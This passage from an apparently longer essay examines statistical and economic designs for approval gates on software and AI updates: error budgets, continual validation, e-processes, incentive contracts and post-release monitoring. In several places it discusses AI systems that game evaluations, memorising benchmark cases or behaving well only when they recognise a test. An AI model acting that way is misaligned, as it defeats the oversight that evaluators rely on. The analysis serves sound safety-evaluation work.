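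In the running example, 20% of candidates are unsafe and 20% of those pass, so each submission has a 4% chance of being unsafe and approved anyway. If every update carried this risk independently, the chance of having released at least one unsafe version would reach 50% after 17 updates. A stricter test only delays the problem. In the worst case, where every update is unsafe and each has a 0.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one has passed exceeds 50% after 139 updates.

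### Small losses that add up

A system can also get worse even when every test result is correct. A gate for updates often requires only that the new version is not much worse than the current one, because requiring improvement would block updates that are cheaper or better in other ways. The largest loss allowed is the *non-inferiority margin*. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the margin is one percentage point. Ten updates can each lose one point and pass, and the refusal rate falls to 85%. The gate would have blocked the same drop in a single update.

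Errors accumulate when each trial compares a new drug with the latest one shown to be not much worse than its predecessor. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. It is more likely with software, because a company can change a program much faster than a drug and can use earlier test results to design the next version.

Comparing every update with the original version limits the total loss to one margin, but it doesn't protect improvements. If earlier updates had raised the model's refusal rate to 99%, an update that lowered it to 94% would still pass.

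### An error budget for medical software

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for policies that avoid both problems. (This is a different Feng from the one whose method corrects for the mistakes of AI judges.) Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which don't change after approval. That year it proposed letting manufacturers describe in advance how they would check updates and then, without asking again, deploy the ones that passed. It didn't specify what those checks should be.

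Feng and colleagues treat approval as *online hypothesis testing*, in which hypotheses arrive one at a time and the tester must decide on each before seeing the next. The manufacturer can propose a new model at every time step. The policy assumes that each model is unacceptable until newly collected patient data provide strong evidence that it is acceptable. For diagnostic software, they measure sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An acceptable update is within the margin on both and better on at least one.

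One measure of error is the *bad approval count*, the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one version approved earlier, so a gradual decline counts as an error even when every step is small.

The other measure, *bad approval and benchmark ratios*, allows more mistakes from a manufacturer that makes real progress. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved strictly better than the previous benchmark. The policy limits the number of bad approvals divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks, and limits the share of bad benchmarks in the same way. If the policy divided by the number of approvals instead, a manufacturer could lower the ratio by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

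The policy that controls the bad approval count has a budget of error probability, which Feng and colleagues set at 0.2 in their simulations. Testing a proposal uses part of the budget, equal to the highest probability of approving it wrongly. That amount returns to the budget when the test drops out of the window. If the budget is divided evenly over a window of 15 steps, each proposal gets about 1.3%. With an infinite window, nothing would return, and eventually the policy could hardly approve even good updates. The policy that controls the ratios also gets extra budget whenever it finds a new benchmark.

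The policy compares each proposal with all earlier approvals, from the oldest version to the newest, and stops at the first comparison the proposal fails. To be approved, a bad update must wrongly pass the first comparison it ought to fail. The probability of a wrong approval is therefore no higher than the probability of wrongly passing that one comparison, so the additional comparisons don't use up the budget quickly.

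Feng and colleagues simulated three situations with a margin of five percentage points. In the first, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second, proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, each proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures. The table shows the sensitivity of the approved software.

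| Approval policy | Steady decline (at the end) | Rise and fall (at the end) | Large improvements (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Budget for the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
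| Budget for the ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Comparing only with the latest version led to a loss of about seven points when proposals were steadily declining. Comparing only with the first version let through about 42 updates in the second situation, many of them bad. The budgets avoided both failures. They approved good updates more slowly in the third situation, but every policy that allowed updates ended up with almost the same sensitivity. The argument for a budget rests mainly on the first situation, which the researchers designed to produce bio-creep. In the second, comparing with the latest version did slightly better than the budgets.

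Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the decisions in between to an automated policy.

### When conditions change

These policies also depend on updates that were better on last month's patients being better on next month's. In another simulation, the proposed updates were worse on average but looked better at certain points in a repeating cycle. The policy that limits the bad approval count averaged 68.7% specificity there, compared with 71.1% for never updating.

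A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), proposed a policy that learns how cautious to be. The policy weights many approval strategies, from ones that approve new versions readily to ones that require a lot of evidence, and gives more weight to those that have worked well so far. It can deploy a weighted mixture of versions and can abstain from making a prediction for a fixed penalty. In simulations and on real data, it abstained more when performance often dropped and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable.

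Feng proves that the policy's average loss stays below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin. The proof requires that conditions change by only a limited amount from one period to the next, and that someone supplies the correct answer for every case used to monitor the software.

A limit on average loss is less useful for preventing disasters. Losses in this model range from 0 to 1. If abstaining has a loss of 0.10 and the margin is 0.02, the limit is 0.12. Nine periods with a loss of 0.02 and one with the maximum loss of 1 average 0.118, which is within that limit. The model also cannot represent a failure so harmful that no number of good periods could offset it.

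### A fresh test for every version

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, October 2026) proposes *continual validation*, a method that limits the chance of ever approving a bad version, however many updates there are. The paper applies it to AI agents that analyse data and make decisions, such as whether two drug products are equivalent. The error to control is a false positive, such as declaring the products equivalent when they differ.

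One update can change an agent's error rate drastically. Sun and colleagues cite an agent designed to keep its error rate below 10%. When its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, its estimated error rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78%. Testing each component separately isn't enough, because combining components can also raise the error rate. In one of their examples, two statistical tests each have an error rate of about 5%, but an analyst that tries the second whenever the first finds nothing has an error rate of 5.87%.

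Before the first update, the tester sets the highest acceptable error rate for a decision, 5% in their experiments, and the highest acceptable risk of ever approving a version that is over its limit, 0.5%. The limit for each version is slightly below 5%:

(0.05 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005) = 4.52%

This allows for the possibility that the version in use was approved by mistake. The tester also prepares scenarios in which the right answer is known. One example is a simulated study of two products that differ by just enough not to count as equivalent, with 36 volunteers, 10% of whom drop out. Finally, the tester chooses a reference analysis, a standard statistical method whose error rate has a known upper limit.

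For each update, the tester then does the following:

1. Freeze the new version, including its model, instructions, tools and code.
2. Add scenarios if the version uses a kind of information that the existing ones don't vary.
3. Set the update's share of the total risk and fix the number of simulated datasets.
4. Simulate new datasets in every scenario, and run the new version and the reference analysis on them.
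5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the new version's error rate in each scenario.
6. Deploy the version if every bound is at or below 4.52%, and otherwise keep the old one.
7. Tell the developer the result.

The share of the risk shrinks with the square of the update number. If B is the total available for updates, then update number r gets

share = 6 × B / (π² × r²)

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than B. In the experiments, B is 0.4%, because the tester reserves the other 0.1% for uncertainty about the reference analysis. The first update gets 0.24%, the second 0.06% and the tenth 0.0024%. Updates that fail also use up their shares, because otherwise a developer could resubmit until something passed, with the same chance of success each time.

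By the theorem, the probability of ever approving a version that is over the limit in any of its test scenarios is at most 0.5%. Such a version can pass only if the bound for the scenario with its highest error rate comes out too low. The probability of this is at most the update's share, and the shares and the reserve add up to 0.5%. Adding scenarios doesn't increase the risk, because a version has to pass in all of them.

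The result holds even if the developer is trying to get a bad version approved and has seen every earlier test, because the test data don't exist until the version is frozen. It also holds whatever share of the updates are bad, so the tester doesn't need to know that share.

Later updates need more simulated datasets, but the number grows slowly. If a new version never makes a false positive that the reference analysis doesn't also make, it needs 1,414 datasets per scenario as the first update and 4,050 as the thousandth. These numbers are low because the tester only has to measure how the new version differs from the reference analysis. Without that comparison, the same version would need about 28,000 datasets as the first update to have a 90% chance of passing.

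### Results with an AI developer

Sun and colleagues tested the method on an agent for drug equivalence studies and another that decides whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and, in each of ten rounds, proposed one update meant to make the agent more useful. They repeated this 20 times with each approval method.

| Method of approval | Drug studies: runs with a version over 5% | Product launches: runs with a version over 5% |
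|---|---|---|
| Deploy every update | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Deploy updates that improve performance | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Reuse a fixed benchmark | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Choose only from options tested in advance | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Error rates reached 9.8% in the drug studies and 18.3% in the product launches with no validation, but never exceeded 4.5% and 4.4% with continual validation. To assess how many good updates the method blocked, Sun and colleagues measured *power*, the chance that the agent finds a real effect or equivalence. They compared it with the power reached by deploying every update that raised power and was truly within the limit. Continual validation reached 82% of that level in the drug studies and 96% in the product launches. Choosing from options tested in advance was just as safe but reached only 52% and 80%, because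 it couldn't use the developer's new decision rules.

For the product launches, approving updates because they improved performance was worse than having no check, and one version had an error rate of 81.7%. An agent that says yes more often finds more real effects but also makes more false positives, so selecting for power also selects for false positives.

Twenty clean runs are weak evidence for the 0.5% figure, because alone they would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, and each lasted only ten updates. The figure comes from the theorem and depends on its assumptions. The method also rejects some acceptable versions. It will almost always reject a version whose error rate is exactly at the limit, however many datasets the tester simulates. Two of the 30 versions rejected for the product launches had true error rates slightly below the limit.

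### Why a reused benchmark stops working

The fixed benchmark failed in four of the runs on drug studies, although the tester applied it to every update. As an extreme example of how a benchmark can fail, suppose a version has memorised the stored test cases, gives the reference analysis's answer on each of them, and outputs yes for everything else. It passes every time, but on new data it is wrong whenever the right answer is no. Similarly, a model that refused all 520 AdvBench prompts but complied with every other harmful request would show no failures on AdvBench.

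A milder version of this can happen without anyone cheating. A developer who tries many settings on the same test cases and keeps the most permissive one that passes benefits from luck, just like a developer who picks the best-scoring candidate. Testing the frozen version on cases drawn after the freeze removes that advantage.

But new cases from the same list of scenarios can leave gaps. A version could follow the reference analysis for studies with 24, 36 or 48 volunteers, the sizes used in the original drug scenarios, and approve studies of any other size. In the experiments, the harmful updates that passed the fixed benchmark exceeded the limit only in scenarios it didn't cover. For the product launches, all six harmful updates exceeded the limit in scenarios that the benchmark happened to cover, so the benchmark worked.

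Sun and colleagues therefore add scenarios drawn at random after each version is frozen. They use 580 at the first update and gradually more at later ones, so that a version that passes is very likely to be within the limit in all but 1% of the scenarios that could have been drawn. In an additional experiment on drug studies, random scenarios led the tester to reject 12 updates that raised the error rate at untested study sizes, and the agent still reached 79% of the attainable power.

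### Stopping when the result looks good

Errors can also accumulate within a single test. In one run on product launches, the AI developer proposed checking the sales data every day instead of once after 14 days. This raised the error rate to 17%, because it gave a useless feature many chances to look successful. Continual validation rejected the update. The developer responded with a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the threshold for the last day.

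The same thing can happen in a safety evaluation. By the rule of three, 299 responses with no harmful ones are enough to reject a harm rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, but only if the tester decided on 299 in advance. If the tester instead continues until 299 responses in a row are harmless, a system with a harm rate of 1 in 100 will reach that point after about 1,900 responses on average.

One solution is to fix the number of trials before starting, as continual validation does. Another is *always-valid inference*, which lets the tester look at the results after every trial and stop at any time. The tester in effect bets against the claim that the system is unsafe, starting with an evidence score of 1 and multiplying it by some factor after each trial. If the system is unsafe, the factors must average at most 1, so the tester can't expect to gain from the bet. The system passes if the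 score ever reaches 20.

An unsafe system has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. If the chance were higher, a gambler who started with one unit and stopped on reaching 20 would finish with more than one on average, which is impossible in a game that isn't favourable. Statisticians call the running total an *e-process* and this result Ville's inequality.

For example, suppose a system is unsafe if its harm rate is at least 1 in 100, and the tester hopes to show the rate is closer to 1 in 200. A harmless response multiplies the evidence by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and a harmful one halves it. With no harmful responses, the system passes after 595 trials. Each harmful response adds about 138 trials. The test takes longer than a fixed run of 299 trials, but a single failure doesn't end it, and the tester can continue as long as necessary.

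*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies this idea to a system that writes an answer, scores it, revises it and must decide when to release it. The factors in the example above come from known harm rates, but no one knows how such scores are distributed. Cho and Sun instead collect wrong answers that received high scores and count how many scored at least as high as the new answer. The new answer's score counts as evidence only if few of them did.

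One test of the method used programming problems. A small model made ten attempts at each problem and received the results of 30 tests, while 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. On 30 problems, the model never found a correct program. A rule that released a program when the model seemed confident released a wrong one on 23 of these, and a rule that waited for a stable score released a wrong one on seven. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the e-process released no wrong programs on these problems. It still released a correct program on 77% of the 148 problems that the model could solve, though it took about six attempts on average instead of two.

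The guarantee assumes that, after each attempt, the next score on an unsolvable problem is no more likely to be high than a score from the collection of wrong answers. One of the paper's own examples seems to violate this assumption. The model's programs for that problem were wrong every time but always passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Each attempt multiplied the evidence by about 1.19. The evidence had reached 5.5 when the experiment stopped after ten attempts, and would have passed the threshold of 10 on the 14th. Because the e-process counted the same mistake as new evidence each time, it does not protect against mistakes that the tests repeatedly miss.

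Smaller departures from the assumption also add up. Cho and Sun show that a 5% limit on the risk rises to about 13% after 50 steps if the scores' behaviour can differ by 1% at each step from what the method assumes, and no step can more than double the evidence.

### How far the guarantees apply to safety gates

Continual validation could be used for safety by replacing the false positive rate with the harm rate. The shrinking budget would not be a serious obstacle. Suppose the limit is 1 harmful response in 1,000 and the total allowed risk of ever approving a version above that limit is 0.5%. Without a reference system for comparison, the first update would need about 5,800 trials with no harmful responses in each scenario, and the hundredth would need about 15,000. A stricter limit would increase these numbers much more. With a limit of one in a million, the same updates would need about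 5.8 million and 15 million trials.

The method is best suited to systems that can do only a few things. If software confines a model to a fixed set of procedures, and ordinary code computes the decision in each, the tester can count an error whenever any of the procedures would produce one. The model can't make more errors than this count, whichever procedures it chooses. Sun and colleagues point out that the developer can then replace the model or edit its instructions without another test, as long as the procedures stay the same. This might work for a customer service agent that can only grant refunds under fixed rules or pass the case to a person, but not for a general assistant, which can write anything.

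The simulation specifies the right answers in the drug scenarios, but in a safety evaluation someone has to judge whether each response is harmful, and judges make mistakes. A judge that misses harmful responses would affect the evaluation of every update. Giving each update a smaller share of the risk would not correct this error, because the budget covers only chance variation in the sample of test cases.

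The theorem also requires that a version be unable to distinguish simulated cases from real ones. This assumption is reasonable for a drug study, which the agent receives as a table of measurements. It is doubtful for language models, since GPT-5.2 correctly identified nearly all of OpenAI's usual evaluations as tests when asked. Simulations based on real conversations come closer to meeting the requirement.

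There is also no guarantee about harms outside the tested scenarios. For the drug studies, Sun and colleagues tried 690 scenarios that the tests hadn't used. The approved versions stayed at or below 5% in at least 666 of them, and the worst rate was 5.8%. But they also prove that a version can be within the limit in every tested scenario and still be almost always wrong when some factor that those scenarios held constant becomes large. They recommend that every update declare what information it uses, that software enforce the declaration, and that the tester add scenarios for anything new.

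A developer can follow this advice for a program that reads a fixed set of measurements. Following it is much harder for a model that gains access to the web or learns to work on a task for days, because nobody can list everything the model might then encounter. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed the new failures of its long-running model, so a lifetime risk of 0.5% calculated from those evaluations would not have included them.

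## How does the gate change which systems developers submit?

So far the base rate has been fixed, with 200 of the 1,000 candidates unsafe whatever the pass mark. But developers choose what to submit, and they usually know more about their systems than the gatekeeper does. A developer who expects a system to fail may not submit it, while one who thinks a lenient test could miss the problem may submit it anyway. The pass mark therefore changes the mix of candidates as well as which of them pass.

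### When an unsafe system is worth submitting

Suppose a developer knows that its system is unsafe and cares only about money. Submitting the system costs C, a pass brings a profit of R before that cost, and the system passes with probability m. Submitting is worthwhile if m × R is greater than C, or

m > C / R

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with drug trials. A trial costs $10 million, and the regulator's test approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a drug it knows is ineffective would spend $10 million for an expected return of $5 million. It doesn't run the trial, so every approved drug is effective. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected return is $50 million and the company runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved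 drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test is the same. To deter these companies when approval is worth $1 billion, the test would have to approve fewer than 1% of ineffective drugs.

The same reasoning changes the comparison of pass marks in the running example. Suppose that testing costs $10 million, release is worth $80 million, and developers know which of their systems are unsafe. Submitting an unsafe system is then profitable on average only if its chance of passing is above 12.5%. Under the moderate pass mark that chance is 20%, so developers submit all 200 unsafe systems, and 40 pass. Under the strict mark it is 10%, so they submit none. The strict mark therefore prevents 40 false clearances, instead of the 20 it would prevent if developers submitted the same systems under both marks. It still adds 80 false blocks, which is now two for each false clearance prevented instead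 of four.

Profits differ between developers, though. One that expected $800 million from release would submit an unsafe system even under the very strict mark, which lets 3% of unsafe systems through. The gate first deters developers with the least money at stake, so the unsafe systems still submitted are the most profitable. Those may well be the ones that would reach the most users.

### Cheap retries

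A test strict enough to deter a company that gets one attempt may not deter one that gets several. Suppose the regulator in the drug example tightens the test until an ineffective drug passes only 0.5% of the time. If approval is worth $1 billion, a single trial has an expected return of $5 million, which is less than its $10 million cost. But if the same $10 million covers three independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%. The expected return rises to $15 million, so the company has a reason to submit the drug.

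Charging for retries helps only if the charge is high enough. If each retry costs $10 million, every attempt loses money on average, so the company never starts. If each retry costs $1 million, a company that has failed once would pay for another chance worth $5 million, and it would keep paying until it passed. That would take 200 attempts on average and cost $209 million in total, for a profit of $1 billion. The entry condition therefore has to hold for the cheapest retry as well as for the first attempt.

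### Contracts based on the strength of the evidence

Bates and colleagues propose replacing the fixed pass mark with a contract:

1. The regulator publishes a menu of rules, each of which turns trial results into a licence to earn up to a certain amount.
2. The developer picks a rule, or declines to take part.
3. It pays C to run the trial.
4. It receives the licence that its chosen rule gives for the results.

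The regulator allows only rules under which a bad product earns a licence worth at most C on average, so a developer who knows its product is bad can't expect to make money. Dividing the licence's value under such a rule by C gives an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad.

The evidence score in the earlier example of a test that can stop at any time is an e-value. If the trial costs $10 million, the licence is worth $10 million times the final score. The developer could earn about $45 million after 300 harmless responses and no harmful ones, and $1 billion after 915. For an unsafe system, the licence would be worth on average at most the $10 million the developer paid for the trial.

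A developer can also choose an all-or-nothing rule. Bates and colleagues prove that this is the best choice for a developer that knows its product is good and wants the highest expected profit. If the developer pays C to seek full approval worth R, the rule it picks is an ordinary statistical test that a bad product passes with probability C/R. For a developer that pays $10 million, that probability is 1% if approval is worth $1 billion and 10% if it is worth $100 million. The regulator doesn't need to know how large the market is, because the developer's choice sets the strictness of the test.

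The guarantee concerns the worst case for the regulator, a population almost entirely of bad products. If bad products can make money, developers will submit them, some will pass by luck, and the regulator will do more harm than good. Nobody submits bad products if they can't make money, so nothing is lost. Bates and colleagues show that a contract does as well as possible in the worst case if and only if it makes bad products unprofitable. In a population of mostly good products, a looser contract could do better, since it would approve more of them.

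They also check whether the US Food and Drug Administration's standards meet this condition. The table gives the expected profit from testing a placebo, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Standard (chance that a placebo passes) | Approval worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both successful (0.0625%) | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
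| One stricter trial (0.5%) | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Two trials, at least one successful (4.94%) | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The usual standard of two successful trials deters companies from submitting placebos, except when they could expect the profits of the most profitable drugs. The loosest standard does not deter them even when they could expect only a typical drug's profits. That standard is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay, all of which make submitting a placebo less attractive.

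*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to trials that the developer can stop at any time. A contract deters bad products if a developer can't expect to profit from one, whatever stopping rule it uses. When the regulator pays out only at the end, this holds exactly when the reward divided by C is an e-process, the running version of an e-value. A developer can then collect as much extra data as it wants without paying again, because the new results update the old score instead of replacing it. If it could discard a bad score and restart at 1 without paying again, the problem of cheap retries would return.

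The regulator can also release rewards in stages, for example by letting a company sell to a few customers first. By Ville's inequality, a bad product's score reaches a level a with probability at most 1/a, so a reward of r at that level pays its developer at most r/a on average. The sum of these averages must not exceed the fee, C. If the fee is $10 million, the regulator could offer $1 billion when the score reaches 100. It could instead offer $50 million at a score of 10 and another $500 million at 100, since each reward would average at most $5 million for a bad product. The developer would then receive some of the reward earlier, but the total would fall to $550 million.

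Chugg and colleagues assume that the developer pays once, at the start, and that further data are free. An earlier version of the contract, by Bates and colleagues, allows a charge for each stage but fixes the maximum number of stages in advance.

### Developers who are unsure of their own product

These contracts deter developers who know that their product is bad. Bates and colleagues concede that drug companies seldom know this. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) studies companies that have only a private estimate. Its main idea is that the decision to submit reveals something about that estimate, because a company that was too pessimistic would not have submitted.

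In the drug example with a $100 million prize, a trial is worthwhile if the chance of passing is at least 10%. A company that thinks its drug has probability q of being ineffective estimates its chance of passing as 0.05 × q + 0.80 × (1 − q). This is at least 10% when q is at most 93%, so a company can be 93% sure that its drug doesn't work and still run the trial. If every company were that pessimistic, 47% of approved drugs would be ineffective. With the same test and prize, no ineffective drugs would be approved if companies knew which drugs worked, because they wouldn't run trials of the ones that didn't.

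In general, let a be the chance that a bad product passes, b the chance that a good one passes, and k the ratio C/R. For companies that maximise expected profit, the share of approved products that are bad is at most

(a / k) × (b − k) / (b − a)

Shi and colleagues prove that no better limit is possible without more information about the companies. The formula is useful only when a is below k. Above that point, even a company certain its product is bad would submit it, and the approved products could all be bad.

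Risk-averse companies need better odds. Suppose a company has $20 million and values money by its logarithm, so that doubling its wealth is always worth the same. It would run the $10 million trial only if it had at least a 29% chance of winning the $100 million, which lowers the limit on bad approvals from 47% to 12%. An equally risk-averse company with $10 billion would still enter at about 10%, because $10 million is a tiny share of its wealth, so risk aversion does little to keep out large developers.

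Loosening the test can also cause a sudden change in which developers apply. In one example from Shi and colleagues, 10% of companies think their product has a 30% chance of being bad, and the other 90% put the chance at 80%. A trial costs 40% of the reward. As the regulator raises the permitted false approval rate, the first group starts applying when the rate reaches about 16%, and the second when it reaches about 32%. When the second group enters, the share of approved products that are bad jumps from 16% to 58%. A gatekeeper who relaxed the pass mark gradually and watched the results would get no warning of this jump.

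### A standard that is stricter than it needs to be

A test that deters bad products may also deter good ones. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) count the losses both from bad products that are approved and from good products that are not. (A different Hossain and colleagues studied the shared errors of AI judges.) In their model, a company knows how effective its product is and decides whether to enter and how many people to test it on. The regulator approves the product if the *p-value*, the probability of results at least this good from a product no better than existing ones, is below a threshold.

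For any threshold, companies enter only if their product's effectiveness is above a certain level. Loosening the threshold lowers that level. At the *critical threshold*, a product exactly as good as existing ones would break even. Such a product passes with a probability equal to the threshold whatever the size of the trial, so its maker would run the smallest trial allowed. By the entry condition, the critical threshold is therefore the cost of entering with the smallest trial divided by the revenue.

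If the regulator is stricter than this, no bad products enter, so there are no false approvals. Loosening the threshold up to the critical point brings in more good products without bringing in bad ones. If the threshold is loosened further, false approvals begin and tend to rise, while fewer good products go unapproved. The best threshold is therefore never stricter than the critical one, however much worse the regulator considers a false approval than a missed good product. For an AI gate, this would mean that a pass mark can be too strict even for a regulator who cares almost entirely about safety.

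When the threshold loosens, the new products may be only slightly better than existing ones, and such products fail often. The failure rate among good products that enter can then rise, even though the total number of good products reaching the market increases. A regulator that looks only at the products it receives could easily miss the increase in the total.

Hossain and colleagues found that, at typical revenues, the critical threshold for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines roughly agrees with the common standard of 0.05. For a cancer drug earning about $5 billion, the critical threshold was between 0.1 and 0.2, so they suggest the current standard may discourage effective drugs with lower revenues. But they used rough public figures for costs and revenues, and no data on which drugs companies submitted or which ones worked. The agency also usually expects two successful trials, and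 Bates and colleagues calculated that a placebo passes both only once in 1,600 attempts.

The two papers also include different costs. Bates and colleagues include only the $50 million for the final trials. Hossain and colleagues include research and development, with a median fixed cost of about $650 million for a cancer drug. With $10 billion at stake, the break-even pass probability is 0.5% using the smaller cost and at least 6.5% using the larger. The larger cost is the right one for a company deciding whether to develop a drug at all. Once the company has developed the drug, it has already spent that money, so only the cost of the trials can deter it.

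### Weak rules on one part of the supply chain

Developers also respond to a rule by changing how safe they make their systems. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build an AI product in turn. A generalist creates a general-purpose model with some level of safety, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can add more. The companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either company or both.

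The table applies their formulas to an even split of revenue, with all costs and revenues scaled to 1.

| Rule | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
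| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the generalist invests in safety because the specialist won't make up the shortfall if it doesn't. If the specialist must meet a floor of 0.40, the generalist can invest nothing, because the specialist will bring the product up to 0.40 rather than lose the business. Final safety then falls from 0.50 to 0.40. With an even split, safety falls for any floor between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower floor changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety but takes nearly all of the specialist's profit.

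Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever a floor applies only to the specialist and both companies get part of the revenue, some floor just below the unregulated level will backfire. The proof assumes costs of this form, though they expect it to extend to similar forms. Floors on both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer, as in the last row. Each would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule.

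The model leaves out test noise, so the specialist can meet the floor exactly. With a real evaluation, the specialist would probably aim above the floor to be confident of passing, which would make the fall in safety smaller. In the model, safety added late also fully replaces safety added early. That may be true for a medical chatbot's habit of giving careless advice. But if a fault can be fixed only by retraining the generalist's original AI model, the specialist can't make up for it, and a generalist who neglected it would risk losing the specialist's business.

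### Which results carry over to AI

Most AI developers run their own gates. In all the testing models above, the gatekeeper announces a rule and keeps to it, but a company that judges its own system can change the pass mark after seeing the score. Because the company can also release the system whatever the score, no pass mark can deter it from submitting. The entry condition can still apply inside the company, where a product team decides what to send to a safety committee. The team mostly loses time by submitting, and its reward may be a bonus or a promotion. The condition would apply to the company itself if regulators could block a release, a power Amodei has proposed giving them.

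Testing is also cheap compared with training. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 million to test, and release would bring in $5 billion. Once the model is trained, submitting it is worthwhile if its chance of passing is above 0.2%. An unsafe system in the running example passes 20% of the time, so the fee for submitting it would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the developer. Before training, the developer can still avoid the training cost, so the break-even chance is just over 20%, and the same gate could deter a developer from building a model that it expected to be unsafe. The entry condition still applies, but mainly to the decision to train, when the developer knows least about how the model will turn out.

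Competition makes the profit from passing depend on how strict the gate is. Suppose developers who pass share a market worth $1 billion. If ten pass, each earns $100 million, and a $10 million test deters developers from submitting any system with less than a 10% chance of passing. If a stricter gate lets only two through, each earns $500 million, and the break-even chance falls to 2%. Tightening the pass mark lowers an unsafe system's chance of passing but raises the profit if it does pass, so it deters less than a calculation with fixed profits would suggest. Contracts based on e-values are less affected, because they limit what a bad product can earn on average, however large the profit from passing becomes.

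Finally, developers may not know whether their systems are safe. If they have no idea, they will submit either everything or nothing, and the base rate will stay at 20% whatever the pass mark. Shi and colleagues designed their limit for uncertain developers, but it requires an unsafe system's chance of passing to be below C/R. For the $5 billion model, that means below 0.2%, far lower than the error rate of any evaluation described so far.

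A developer can learn more by running the gatekeeper's evaluation privately first. If it submits only the 760 systems that pass, and the official evaluation gives the same results, all 760 pass again, including 40 unsafe ones. The gatekeeper sees only passes, so it can't tell whether the developer builds safe systems or screens out the ones that would fail.

Ignorance also weakens the contracts' guarantee, which requires unsafe systems to have a low evidence score on average. A system that recognises tests may behave perfectly in every trial. After 915 harmless responses, its developer would hold a licence worth $1 billion for a $10 million fee, and might believe that the system was safe.

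## When should a released system be kept, restricted or withdrawn?

A system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass any number of evaluations and still do harm in real use, where people may notice the harm. Release therefore serves as a second test, in which the developer watches what the system does and decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

In the running example, the gate releases 720 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones. Suppose that monitoring flags 30% of the unsafe systems and 1% of the safe ones in a month. It flags 12 unsafe systems and about 7 safe ones, so 62.5% of the flagged systems are unsafe. The unsafe share is 5.3% among all released systems and 3.8% among those not flagged. A flag multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by 30, and a month without a flag multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71.

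If monitoring is equally likely to flag every unsafe system, each month without a flag is further evidence that a system is safe. The middle column of the table shows this case, assuming that the developer withdraws every flagged system. In the last column, half of the unsafe systems cause a kind of harm that monitoring never detects, and monitoring flags 60% of the others each month.

| Months in use | Unsafe share, all equally visible | Unsafe share, half never visible |
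|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 12 | 0.09% | 3.0% |

An early drop in the unsafe share doesn't show which case applies, because the first month looks the same in both. Some harm goes unnoticed because it is rare or comes late. For example, a model might write code with a security flaw that nobody exploits for a year. People who get dangerous help from a model are also unlikely to report it. If a billion uses produce no known harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a billion on the harm rate, but only if every harm comes to light. If only one in a thousand does, the limit is 3 in a million.

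### Thresholds for release and withdrawal

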